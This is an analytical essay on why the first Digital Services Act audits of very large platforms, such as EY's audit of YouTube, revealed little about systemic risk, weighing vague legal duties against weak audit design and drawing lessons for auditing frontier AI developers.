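# Why the first Digital Services Act audits revealed so little: audit design, vague duties, and the lesson for frontier AI

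## What must platforms do, and what must their auditors check?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), is the European Union's main law on how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendation algorithms and user safety. It places the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines, which must look for the harms their services may cause to society, reduce those harms, and pay an outside auditor to judge every year whether they have complied with the law. Nineteen services published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of them and found hundreds of repetitive pages with little about the risks that had prompted the law.

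Some critics blame the thin audits on the auditors and the way companies hire them, while others blame duties worded so loosely that nobody could audit them. The cause also matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop. Whether outsiders could judge a developer against such a threshold any better than the DSA's auditors judged platforms depends a good deal on why the platform audits revealed so little.

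### Which services the law covers

The strictest tier of the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates each one, and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies the company. Below, "very large platform" refers to both kinds of service.

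The European Commission's list of November 2026 has 28 platforms. It includes Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but also Google Maps, Wikipedia, the fashion retailer Zalando and several pornography sites. The same risk duties must apply to all of them, which partly explains why lawmakers wrote those duties so broadly.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties apply to the chatbot's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) and include the yearly audit. DSA auditors will therefore soon examine a frontier AI company's product using the same wording they apply to an online clothes shop.

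### The duties to assess and reduce risk

Under Article 34, very large platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. In place of a definition of systemic risk, the article lists four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
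- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Under the Digital Services Act, companies must also consider how their recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices influence each risk. They must weigh each risk's severity and probability. They must also account for deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and for differences between regions and languages. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

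These rules specify what platforms must assess and when, but not how much damage to "civic discourse" counts as a risk worth recording, or what evidence a diligent company would gather before deciding that a risk is small.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", tailored to the risks that the company has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, from redesigning an interface or adapting a recommender system to verifying age and marking deepfakes. The words "may include, where applicable" introduce the list, so a company can comply without taking most of these measures, and taking all of them does not guarantee compliance. Lawmakers evidently expected the content of the duty to be worked out later, since the Commission may issue guidelines on particular risks, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators,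 must publish yearly reports on recurrent risks and good practice.

The measures under Article 35 are meant to address the risks a company identifies under Article 34. If the company overlooks a risk, its mitigation plan can still look complete, and an auditor who accepts the risk assessment without checking it will miss it too.

### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

Article 37 requires very large platforms to undergo an audit at least once a year, "at their own expense", by an auditor they choose themselves. The audit covers all the obligations in Chapter III of the Act and any commitments the company has made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. The risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 are therefore a small part of what the auditor must check, alongside many other obligations such as those on the forms for reporting illegal content.

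The auditor must be independent of the company. It must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. The company itself checks whether its chosen auditor meets these conditions before signing the contract. A firm that audits the company's accounts is still eligible, and an auditor that lacks some skill, such as analysing algorithms, may use subcontractors.

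On paper, auditors have wide access. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions orally or in writing, and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" their work. Under the Commission's implementing rules, auditors can also demand access to personnel, IT systems and testing environments.

The auditor then writes a report that describes what it examined and how, states its main findings, lists the outside parties it consulted, and gives an audit opinion, which is the overall verdict for the platform. The opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. If the auditor could not examine something or form an opinion, it must explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

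The company has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt a reply, called the audit implementation report. It can decline to follow a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken to fix the breach. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish that report along with its reply, the results of its risk assessment and its mitigation measures. It may first remove confidential information and anything that could endanger the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete versions to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for removing anything.

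### How the Commission told auditors to work

Article 37 contains little detail on audit method. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a binding supplement to the Act, provides that detail. It begins with the audit criteria, which are the standards the auditor uses to judge whether the company met a duty.

Before any audit work starts, Article 5 requires the company to give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Under Article 10, the auditor then defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. If the Act requires something "without undue delay", the company will usually have set its own time limit, which can become the criterion. Holznagel found one such benchmark in the audit of Facebook, where the company interpreted "without undue delay" in the rules on handling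 users' complaints as 72 hours.

If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is too generous, the regulation's preamble provides for a verdict of "positive with comments" about the benchmark, rather than a negative verdict. Whether an auditor may rely on the company's benchmark in this way is contested, since Holznagel reads Article 37 as obliging auditors to interpret the law for themselves.

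Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, meaning the processes by which it monitors its own compliance. For every duty, they must also carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which the regulation defines as assessing information to infer risks or compliance. They are required to test the service itself, including its algorithms, only if they have "reasonable doubts" or decide that their method calls for such tests. Doubts can come from the auditor's professional scepticism, from outside indications such as Commission guidance or reports by the European Board for Digital Services, or from events during the audit, such as a crisis.

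The preamble goes further and states that methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests", such as data scraping, adversarial testing and trials in simulated environments. But a preamble only guides how to interpret the articles. An auditor who does not doubt what the company has supplied, and sees no other need for tests, can finish the audit without checking what a recommender system shows to anyone. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum presents this latitude as deliberate, to let good testing practice develop.

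Auditors have special instructions for checking the risk duties. Under Article 13, they must assess whether the company "diligently identified, analysed, and assessed" its systemic risks. They must examine how the company identified the risks and weighed their probability and severity, whether it did both appropriately, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. Under Article 14, they must assess whether the mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced them.

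These articles call for auditors to do more than review paperwork, because the "whether" questions are about the quality of the company's judgement. Those questions also leave the auditor to interpret the Act's own adjectives and add another, "appropriate". The before-and-after comparison is the closest to something an auditor could measure, but the regulation names no metric for it. Holznagel rejects the reading that auditors need only review the company's process, though he concedes that the many "how" questions could support it.

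Auditors must reach each verdict with a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute. This standard is demanding; EU law requires only limited assurance for companies' sustainability reports, as the accounting firm MHA explains. It is also difficult to apply to the risk duties, since an auditor can hardly be highly confident that a company was diligent without a settled idea of what diligence involves. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why in the report.

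The verdict on a single duty is an audit conclusion. Article 8 combines the conclusions into the overall opinion by a fixed rule:

| Conclusions on the single duties | Overall opinion |
|---|---|
| All positive | Positive |
| At least one positive with comments, none negative | Positive with comments |
| At least one negative | Negative |

The rule for the overall opinion gives every negative conclusion the same weight. A fault in a complaints form makes the opinion negative just as a failure to consider elections does, so the opinion conveys very little about risk. In 2024 every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to the journal Compact (2026). The rule also does not cover missing conclusions. Read literally, it would let a platform receive "positive with comments" even if its auditor had reached no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35, as long as no other conclusion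 was negative.

### The accountants' standard

Neither the Act nor the Delegated Regulation prescribes a professional auditing standard. The Act requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards for these audits, and auditors only have to state in the report template which standards they applied. Auditors used an existing one, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for professional accountants. It is the IAASB's general standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information.

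Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and describe ISAE 3000 as the basis of the first wave of audits. It stayed in use afterwards: BDO (2025), the firm that audited X in the second round, also worked under it. Solarova and colleagues count five ways of gathering evidence that auditors bring to such work from financial auditing:

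- **Inspection:** examining records, policies, samples of code or system settings.
- **Observation:** watching someone carry out a procedure at a particular moment.
- **Inquiry:** asking people who know, typically in interviews with managers.
- **Confirmation:** getting supporting evidence directly from a third party.
- **Re-performance:** carrying out a procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

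These techniques suit a ledger or an approval process, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. Solarova and colleagues argue that the techniques suit a recommender system poorly, because its output changes with every user and session. Re-performance comes closest to testing how the system behaves, but the auditor is still repeating a procedure that the company has written down.

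ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria. MHA lists the qualities they need: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and comprehension. "Diligently" is hard to use as a criterion until someone has turned it into steps or figures. The company's benchmarks offer both, but they may not be neutral because the company under audit wrote them.

### Two distinctions

In a procedural check, the auditor confirms that a process or document exists, for example that the company has a scheme for scoring risks and that its management approved the scores. In a substantive test, the auditor finds out how the system behaves or whether a risk judgement is right. The auditor might open accounts posing as 14-year-olds and record what the feed shows them, or rate a risk from independent evidence and compare the result with the company's score. The regulation's term "substantive analytical procedure"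 can mislead, because it means a review of information, which may involve only the company's files.

The duties also differ in how precise they are. Recommender systems illustrate this because the Act imposes both precise and vague duties on them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* describes this as letting users opt for non-personalised feeds. The duty is precise because it names a specific act. An auditor can list the recommender systems, look for the option in each, switch it on, and check whether the feed still draws on the user's history. If one system has no such option, the company has failed to comply. A little uncertainty remains, because Article 38 does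 not specify whether the choice must persist when the user next opens the app.

Article 35 applies to the same recommender systems, but its duty is open-ended because it depends on undefined standards. If a feed steers some teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting, the company must respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The auditor can run the same kind of experiment as before, with test accounts and a log of what they see. Suppose the harmful videos fall from 6% of recommendations to 4%. Even if the measurement is excellent, the auditor still has to decide whether that fall is effective enough, and the article sets no threshold.

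The Commission anticipated part of this difficulty. The preamble to the Delegated Regulation says auditors should adapt their methods to whether a duty is one of means or of results, and to whether judging it "requires contextual interpretations". It gives the example of Article 28(1), another open-ended duty, which requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for the privacy, safety and security of minors. Auditors should break the assessment into steps, asking whether the platform has tools for checking age, whether those tools are effective, how the company monitors them, and whether it can detect people who use the service to harm children. An auditor can gather evidence on each of these questions, but the auditor, or the company in its benchmark, still has to decide how many under-age users an age check may let through and still count as effective.

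## What did the 2024 audit reports conclude, and against what criteria?

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. EY did ten, including those of every Google and Meta service, Deloitte did four and KPMG did three. (*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) gives EY's total as nine but lists ten services.) X chose the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

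### Negative opinions, mostly positive conclusions

Almost every service received a negative overall opinion. *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, reports 18 of 19. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports 84% negative and 11% with no overall opinion, which is 16 services and two services respectively. The difference seems to depend on how one classifies the audits in which a Commission investigation kept the auditor from giving an overall opinion. Wikipedia was the one clear exception, with "positive with comments".

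The verdicts on individual duties were much more favorable. KPMG counts 72% as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative. KPMG had audited three of the 19 services, so it was partly counting its own verdicts. But *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) gives a similar picture, reporting that auditors found companies had complied, on average, with more than 85% of the requirements.

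The two results are consistent because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and auditors gave many conclusions. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY gave separate conclusions on 65 provisions of the Act.

The word "negative" also covers two opinions that accountants distinguish. An adverse opinion means the failures are so serious or widespread that the company did not comply as a whole, while a qualified opinion means it complied except in the respects the auditor lists. EY gave YouTube a "Qualified (Negative) Opinion", finding that the service had complied "in all material respects" apart from the listed exceptions, so one could fairly call the audit either failed or largely clean.

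KPMG's three percentages for single duties add up to 100, so they must leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) counts nine services with several such disclaimers, and leaving them out can change the results a good deal. Meta (2024) announced that its auditor had found full compliance on over 90% of the 54 provisions that received a conclusion. Another 14, about a fifth of the total, received none because the Commission was investigating Meta on those points. For Facebook, Holznagel's list of the 14 includes the main duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk and the duty to protect minors, so Meta's 90% figure excludes the duties that most concern the platform's effects on society.

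The failures auditors found were mostly administrative. KPMG found that negative conclusions were most common for the tools for reporting illegal content, terms and conditions, and transparency reports, in which platforms publish figures about their content moderation. Typical reasons were missing internal controls, gaps in records, and samples in which staff had processed notices late. At Facebook and Instagram, EY found five faults. Four concerned published information. For example, the advertising library didn't explain why Meta had taken down certain ads. The fifth was that Facebook Dating lacked an opt-out from personalised recommendations, a fault Meta had already fixed.

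### What auditors concluded about systemic risk

Auditors found few failures to meet the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, compared the conclusions on these articles in all 19 reports. For 14 services, the conclusions were "positive" or "positive with comments", meaning the auditors found that the company had looked for systemic risks and responded to them as the law requires. Auditors disclaimed an opinion for four services under Commission investigation (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok). Only X received negative conclusions, from FTI, on Articles 34(2) and 35(1).

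Auditors were most comfortable with Article 34(3), the record-keeping duty, on which nearly every service got a plain "positive". They added more comments on the broader duties, and KPMG reports that half of the services received "positive with comments" on Article 34.

Albert describes the checks behind these conclusions as procedural. Auditors looked at whether the company had documented a process for assessing risk and linked the risks it found to mitigation measures, and whether its policies and paperwork broadly matched the Act's formal requirements. The comments were also procedural, and KPMG summarises them as observations about the lack of a formal process and of the related training, controls and written procedures.

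The auditors in at least three reports (KPMG for AliExpress, Deloitte for Booking.com and EY for Google Search) recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature is likely to have the "critical impact" that calls for a fresh risk assessment. According to Albert, they did not suggest that any particular feature should have had such an assessment before launch. That would have required them to propose a threshold for "critical impact", which the Act does not define.

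Albert cites TikTok's withdrawal of its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU as an example of what can happen when a company overlooks this step. An auditor who checks only for a policy could pass a company that had just launched a similar programme.

### How EY audited YouTube's risk assessment

EY's audit of YouTube covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY lists seven criteria for Article 34(1), the duty to assess systemic risks. They closely follow the Act's wording, including the word "diligently".

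Only "diligently" is defined further, and the definition is Google's. The benchmark is the company's "SRA Playbook", an internal manual on how to assess systemic risk, so by that standard Google was diligent if it followed its own manual. EY also assessed the manual and found its method appropriate and in line with the Act, but did not explain what an inadequate manual would have lacked.

EY also set the same margin of error as for the duty to publish a contact point for authorities. The relevant controls had to work for at least 95% of the period, and an error of more than 5% counted as a failure. This margin makes sense for counting late replies to users, but it is hard to say what a 5% error would be in a judgement about elections or children's mental health, although EY also allowed for "other material qualitative variance".

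EY relied mostly on documents. It read the manual, slide decks, meeting invitations and minutes, and confirmed that the relevant staff had reviewed the method and that managers had spent sufficient time on risk. It checked that Google's list of risks covered the categories in the Act, and asked for Google's reasons for ruling out any risk. It then inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and rationale for the probability and severity of each risk, questioned Google's staff further where necessary, and found the assessment appropriate.

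EY also had to examine whether Google had tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. Google's managers described workshops in which product specialists and other participants compared internal and external views. EY sampled the expert organisations that Google had dealt with and inspected invitations, attendance records and blog posts about the events. It accepted these as evidence of whether and how Google had tested its assumptions. But an attendance record shows only that an organisation's staff came to an event, not what they thought of YouTube's risk scores or whether Google changed any score afterwards.

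EY relied even more on management for new features. On 7 February 2024, more than five months into the audit period, Google adopted its policy on which launches need a new risk assessment. Managers told EY that none of the features launched during the period had a critical impact. EY sampled launches, asked managers about each one, and accepted their reasons. It did not name the features in its report.

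EY's closest examination of YouTube's algorithms under Article 34 was an inspection of the documentation and code of "a recommender system". EY confirmed that the main parameters matched those on Google's public transparency site, that the system used people's preferences as an input, and that Google monitored the system's performance. This went further than reading policies, but EY reported no test of what YouTube recommends to users.

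EY's conclusion on Article 34(1) was "positive with comments". It recommended that Google keep evidence of how it decides whether a new feature needs its own assessment, and enough detail on the scoring "to support reperformance of risk rating as part of audit testing". Google's records evidently did not yet allow an auditor to redo the ratings from the start, yet EY concluded with reasonable assurance that the assessment was appropriate. Its conclusion on Article 34(2) was also "positive with comments", and it asked Google to explain in more detail how factors such as recommender systems affect each risk. Its conclusion on Article 34(3) was "positive", without comments.

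EY gave YouTube a "positive" conclusion on Article 35, the duty to mitigate systemic risks, without judging whether any mitigation measure was effective. Two of its three criteria were that Google had put "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in place and that it had considered their impact on users' fundamental rights. EY marked both as not applicable because, by the end of May 2024, Google had not finished validating any of the enhanced measures it had planned in response to its first risk assessment. The third criterion was whether Google had considered if the kinds of measure listed in the Act applied to YouTube. EY was satisfied on this point and with the plans for new measures, so YouTube appears in the summary of results to have met the duty.

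EY's pages on Articles 34 and 35 do not list the risks Google rated as severe, the ones it ruled out, or the mitigation measures it planned. Some of this appears in the risk assessment results that Google publishes separately. But readers cannot learn whether EY would have scored any risk differently. Holznagel infers from EY's wording that the firm probably made no risk judgements of its own.

### No assurance on algorithms

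In the report's "Inherent limitations" section, EY states that it examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithmic systems. It does not give an opinion, a conclusion or "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of those systems, on the grounds that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce the biases of the people who program them.

Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits, KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn, and considers them a surrender. If an algorithm may not work as intended, that is a reason to examine it more closely. Auditors might answer that they promised a verdict only on compliance with each duty, not on the algorithms in general, and that they looked at code where a duty called for it. This defence is fair for a duty to describe a recommender system's main parameters, but much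 weaker for Article 34, which covers risks that stem from the design and functioning of a service, including its algorithms. It is difficult to see how an auditor can be confident that a company has assessed those risks properly while giving no assurance on how the algorithms are designed or operate.

### Criteria that the companies wrote

In its YouTube report, EY states that Google's management was responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks", and that its own professional standards prohibit auditors from developing criteria themselves. EY could still reject a benchmark as insufficient, and would then either find that Google had not met the duty or decline to reach a conclusion.

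Holznagel looked for such a rejection in EY's report on Facebook and found none. EY had mostly copied the text of the Act as its audit criteria, adding Meta's definitions of vague terms where Meta had them. EY and Meta had agreed in their service agreement that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

Some of the definitions are precise, and others add little to the words they define. The Facebook examples below come from Holznagel, and the YouTube examples come from the report Google published.

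| Service | Term in the Act | The company's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | "Timely" and "without undue delay", for users' complaints | 72 hours |
| Facebook | "Frequently", for users who post manifestly illegal content | From seven infringements in a year |
| YouTube | "Rapidly", for users contacting the service | The required steps do not hinder sending the message |
| YouTube | "Diligently", for assessing systemic risks | The method in Google's own manual |

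The two Facebook benchmarks are among the most useful details in the first reports. Once Meta's figure of 72 hours is public, users can compare it with how long their complaints took, and regulators can argue that it is too long. They can also question the other benchmark, under which Meta blocks a user for 24 hours in the region concerned after seven infringements. Holznagel finds this threshold surprisingly generous to offenders. But Meta had set no time limit for notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose reports platforms must handle with priority and "without undue delay".

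YouTube's definition of "rapidly" contains no measure of time, so an auditor could hardly find a breach by measuring how long YouTube took to act. This does not seem to be an isolated case, since KPMG reports that many platforms set benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit. EY refers to scoring thresholds in the manual that defines "diligently", so the manual may well contain figures, but EY's pages on the risk duties do not give them. Readers of those pages therefore learn the name of the company's standard but not enough about it to dispute it.

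The same conclusion can also mean different things in different reports, because each company wrote its own benchmarks and each auditor decided how far to accept them. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on the duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, though their auditors apparently interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

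### How uninformative were the reports?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* makes a strong case that the first risk assessments and audits gave no new information on platforms' risks or on whether mitigation measures work. It gives the example of a TikTok tool that lets teenagers and their parents set a daily limit on screen time. TikTok's initial risk assessment presents the tool as a safeguard, but neither the assessment nor the audit evaluates whether it works. Documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. An auditor with access to "all relevant data" might have asked for such evidence.

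The audits were more informative about other duties. Zornetta examined what all 19 reports reveal about transparency and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the disclosures of nearly all the platforms. Researchers and journalists who use these figures now know to treat them with caution. According to Scott, the audits also found that Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content, and that Apple had been slow to remove apps that failed its checks on developers. Scott rates the audits as more useful, on average, than the companies' own risk assessments, which mostly repeated existing policies.

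Some of these findings led to changes. Scott reports that all the companies agreed to fix the problems, although Albert notes that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The complaint that the audits revealed little is therefore too broad for the reports as a whole, but it is accurate for Articles 34 and 35, where outsiders learned that companies had a process but almost nothing about whether its results were right.

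The European Commission was more satisfied. A Commission official quoted in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* (Bertuzzi, 2024) said that auditors had worked "diligently", that the first round was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting themselves. But the official also said that the Commission was still analysing the reports, had not ruled out regulatory action, and was watching for problems in the audit market.

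Some evidence supports the official's view. Meta says more than 40 of its staff spent over 20,000 hours producing documents, answering requests and meeting the auditor. The YouTube report also shows that EY worked through its procedures duty by duty. But an auditor can work conscientiously and still report little about risk if its procedures consist mainly of reading the company's documents and questioning its managers.

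The official also spoke on 7 November 2024, about three weeks before the deadline for publishing the reports. The Commission receives complete versions while the public gets redacted ones, so it may have seen details that outsiders have not. But redaction explains little of what is missing. As Holznagel points out, a company's right to redact the published report gives auditors no reason to skip the work. Google marks its redactions in the YouTube report and summarises what it removed. The section on Article 34(3) has two, which conceal details of Google's correspondence with regulators. The sections on Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) have none, so the Commission's copy is unlikely to contain much more about how EY judged YouTube's risks.

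## What are the two explanations, and how can they be told apart?

There are two main explanations for why auditors approved most companies' handling of systemic risk without showing whether the companies' risk judgements were right. The vague-duties explanation is that the law gave auditors no definite standard to audit against. The audit-design explanation is that auditors' incentives, methods and access made the audits weak. If vague duties are the problem, the Commission should define them and can leave the audit market alone. If audit design is the problem, defining the duties won't be enough, because companies will still choose and pay their auditors.

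### The case against the wording

*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) examined how auditors checked compliance with Articles 27 and 38, the Act's rules on explaining recommender systems and giving users a choice between them. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of these systems in "plain and intelligible language", and to make the choice between them "directly and easily accessible". The Act only partly explains "main parameters" and doesn't explain the other two phrases, so companies wrote their own definitions.

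The version of the article published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman works, compares these definitions. Pinterest counted its option as directly and easily accessible because users first see it in a pop-up and can later reach it through settings in two clicks. Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users, and "directly" as visible and discoverable. An auditor can count the clicks to reach Pinterest's option but has to judge whether users would discover Snap's. TikTok redacted its definition of "easily accessible", and the audits of YouTube and X mention no definitions for these articles of the Act.

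Chapman argues that nobody can compare audits built on such different readings, or use them to judge how well platforms reduce risk. The reports also rarely mention the data behind a verdict, such as the weight a system gives to each signal or companies' user tests of their own menus. Chapman therefore asks for shared definitions and minimum standards of evidence.

These are among the more specific duties in the Act, yet companies read "easily accessible" in different ways. Vaguer words such as "diligently" and "effective" are likely to cause more disagreement, and Albert finds no settled benchmarks for the main risk duties.

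Auditors make the same complaint. KPMG's *One year of DSA* (2025) argues that open-ended standards force auditors either to adopt the platform's interpretation of words such as "timely" and "reasonable" or to supply their own. It warns of false assurance, since a positive audit may show only how well a platform documents its processes. An audit firm has an interest in blaming the law, but the warning is more credible because it reflects badly on a service KPMG sells. KPMG adds that auditors struggle to understand large, constantly changing algorithms in the time available, a problem that clearer wording would not solve.

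CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry group, raised the problem before the audits began, when the Commission consulted on its draft audit rules. It objected that auditors could face excessive difficulties with some duties "as long as their meaning is not settled", and that letting each auditor choose its own method could produce disparate reports. The audit firm Forvis Mazars expected companies and auditors to have a common understanding of the criteria in the second round, in 2025.

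The argument is most persuasive when applied to an ideal auditor, paid by a public body and given unlimited time and access. Even this auditor would have no threshold for "effective" to compare its measurements with. If it found YouTube in breach, Google could dismiss the finding as one firm's opinion, and the Commission could later disagree with it.

### The case against the audits

The nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics pointed out early on, in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, that platforms would pay for the audits, and asked who would audit the auditors. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the audit rules in the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act, companies' consultation responses, and the services audit firms were advertising. Before the first reports appeared, they warned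 that either traditional auditors would standardise the work until ambitious methods disappeared, or subcontracting and tight timelines would dilute those methods. Traditional accounting firms did dominate the first round.

Holznagel makes the legal argument that Article 37 tells auditors to "assess compliance" with the Act, so the Act itself is the criterion, and auditors have to work out what its undefined words require. Courts routinely do this with words like "reasonable". Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree, as lower courts do, but sees this as an advantage, because companies, auditors and regulators would each put forward a reading of what diligence involves and could gradually reach a consensus.

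Incentives could explain why auditors hold back. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire another one next year. An auditor that publishes a demanding interpretation of "diligently" may lose the client to a firm with a milder one. Accepting the client's manual carries little commercial risk. The Act bans result-based fees, but a company can still consider the result when deciding whether to renew the contract. On this view, auditors already have a commercial reason to be cautious, and the vague wording gives them a way to justify it.

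The auditors' position may also affect the standard. In its response to the draft rules, the Centre for Competition Policy (CCP) warned that a few audit firms would gain the power to set standards, and might set them low because of their incentives and the potential for collusion. If that happened, part of the vagueness in the first audits came from the audit market.

Albert combines the two explanations. Without meaningful benchmarks, auditors could either make subjective judgements or defer judgement as far as possible, and most deferred. Albert thinks they also feared liability, because a clear opinion on a duty under investigation might later contradict the Commission's findings. Albert expects audits of the risk duties to have little value until the Commission clarifies what it wants from them, but also describes the auditors as beholden to the platforms. Albert's account is plausible,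 but it leaves open how much clarification would achieve if companies kept hiring their own auditors.

### Who has to interpret the law?

EY's contract with Meta for the Facebook audit excludes "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY gives no assurance on Google's "legal determinations" in the YouTube report. EY also cautions in the YouTube report that the choice between acceptable measurement techniques, including benchmarks, "can result in materially different measurements", so the verdict may depend on who chooses the benchmark.

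The auditors can defend their approach by citing the European Commission's Delegated Regulation, which points them to the company's benchmarks. CCIA Europe also argued that auditors may assess compliance with the law but may not give legal advice, and so cannot define how a company should comply.

Holznagel replies that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the Act checks only whether the company did what it thinks the Act requires, although Article 37 requires the auditor to check whether it complied with the Act itself. Holznagel reads the reference to benchmarks more narrowly, as an instruction to use compatible metrics. On that reading, if Meta measures how quickly it handles complaints in hours, the auditor should use hours too, but must decide for itself whether 72 hours is fast enough.

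Holznagel has the better legal argument. The Delegated Regulation only supplements the Act and cannot replace the task that Article 37 sets. The Regulation defines a positive conclusion as one that the company "has complied with an audited obligation", and does not mention complying with a benchmark. Under its preamble, auditors should also understand what counts as an appropriate and proportionate measure for children on a particular service, which they can hardly do without interpreting those words. CCIA Europe's point about legal advice is also weak, because an auditor who decides that 72 hours is too slow is assessing compliance, which CCIA Europe agrees is the auditor's job.

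Still, the Commission made it easy for auditors to take the other view, because the same preamble lets a company pass even when the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks. Holznagel's argument also concerns what auditors should have done. Even if they were wrong to leave interpretation to their clients, they may have lacked the guidance or authority to produce a reading that others would accept.

### Can an auditor pass a company against unsuitable criteria?

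According to KPMG, all the first-round reports except those on X and Wikipedia relied on the accountants' standard, ISAE 3000. The standard covers at length cases where an auditor lacks definite criteria.

Under the IAASB's text, an auditor may accept an engagement only if it expects the criteria to be suitable, and "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. Suitable criteria must also be reliable, meaning that different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results.

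An auditor that finds the criteria unsuitable may not give a plain positive conclusion. If it finds the problem before accepting the job and cannot get it fixed, it must decline unless the law requires it to accept, in which case it may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. If it finds the problem later, it must consider withdrawing. If it continues, it must issue a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. In the DSA's terms, the company would get a negative conclusion or no conclusion.

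The audit firms have a reasonable answer to this. Under ISAE 3000, criteria prescribed by law are presumed suitable "in the absence of indications to the contrary", and much of the weighing is left to professional judgement. An auditor who copies out Article 34 as the audit criteria can rely on that presumption. But EY seems to have given such an indication in its Facebook audit when it wrote, in a passage Chapman quotes, that many obligations "needed to be supplemented" by Meta's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions.

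The benchmarks are harder to defend because the presumption does not cover criteria that a company writes for its own audit. The IAASB advises auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them, and it has less concern when the intended users of the report helped to select them. EY addresses its YouTube report to Google, the Commission and the national regulator, but Google alone wrote the manual that defines "diligently".

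Any auditor that gave a positive conclusion on Article 34 under ISAE 3000 was therefore committed to the view that its criteria were good enough. That makes it hard for the firm to argue that no usable standard existed.

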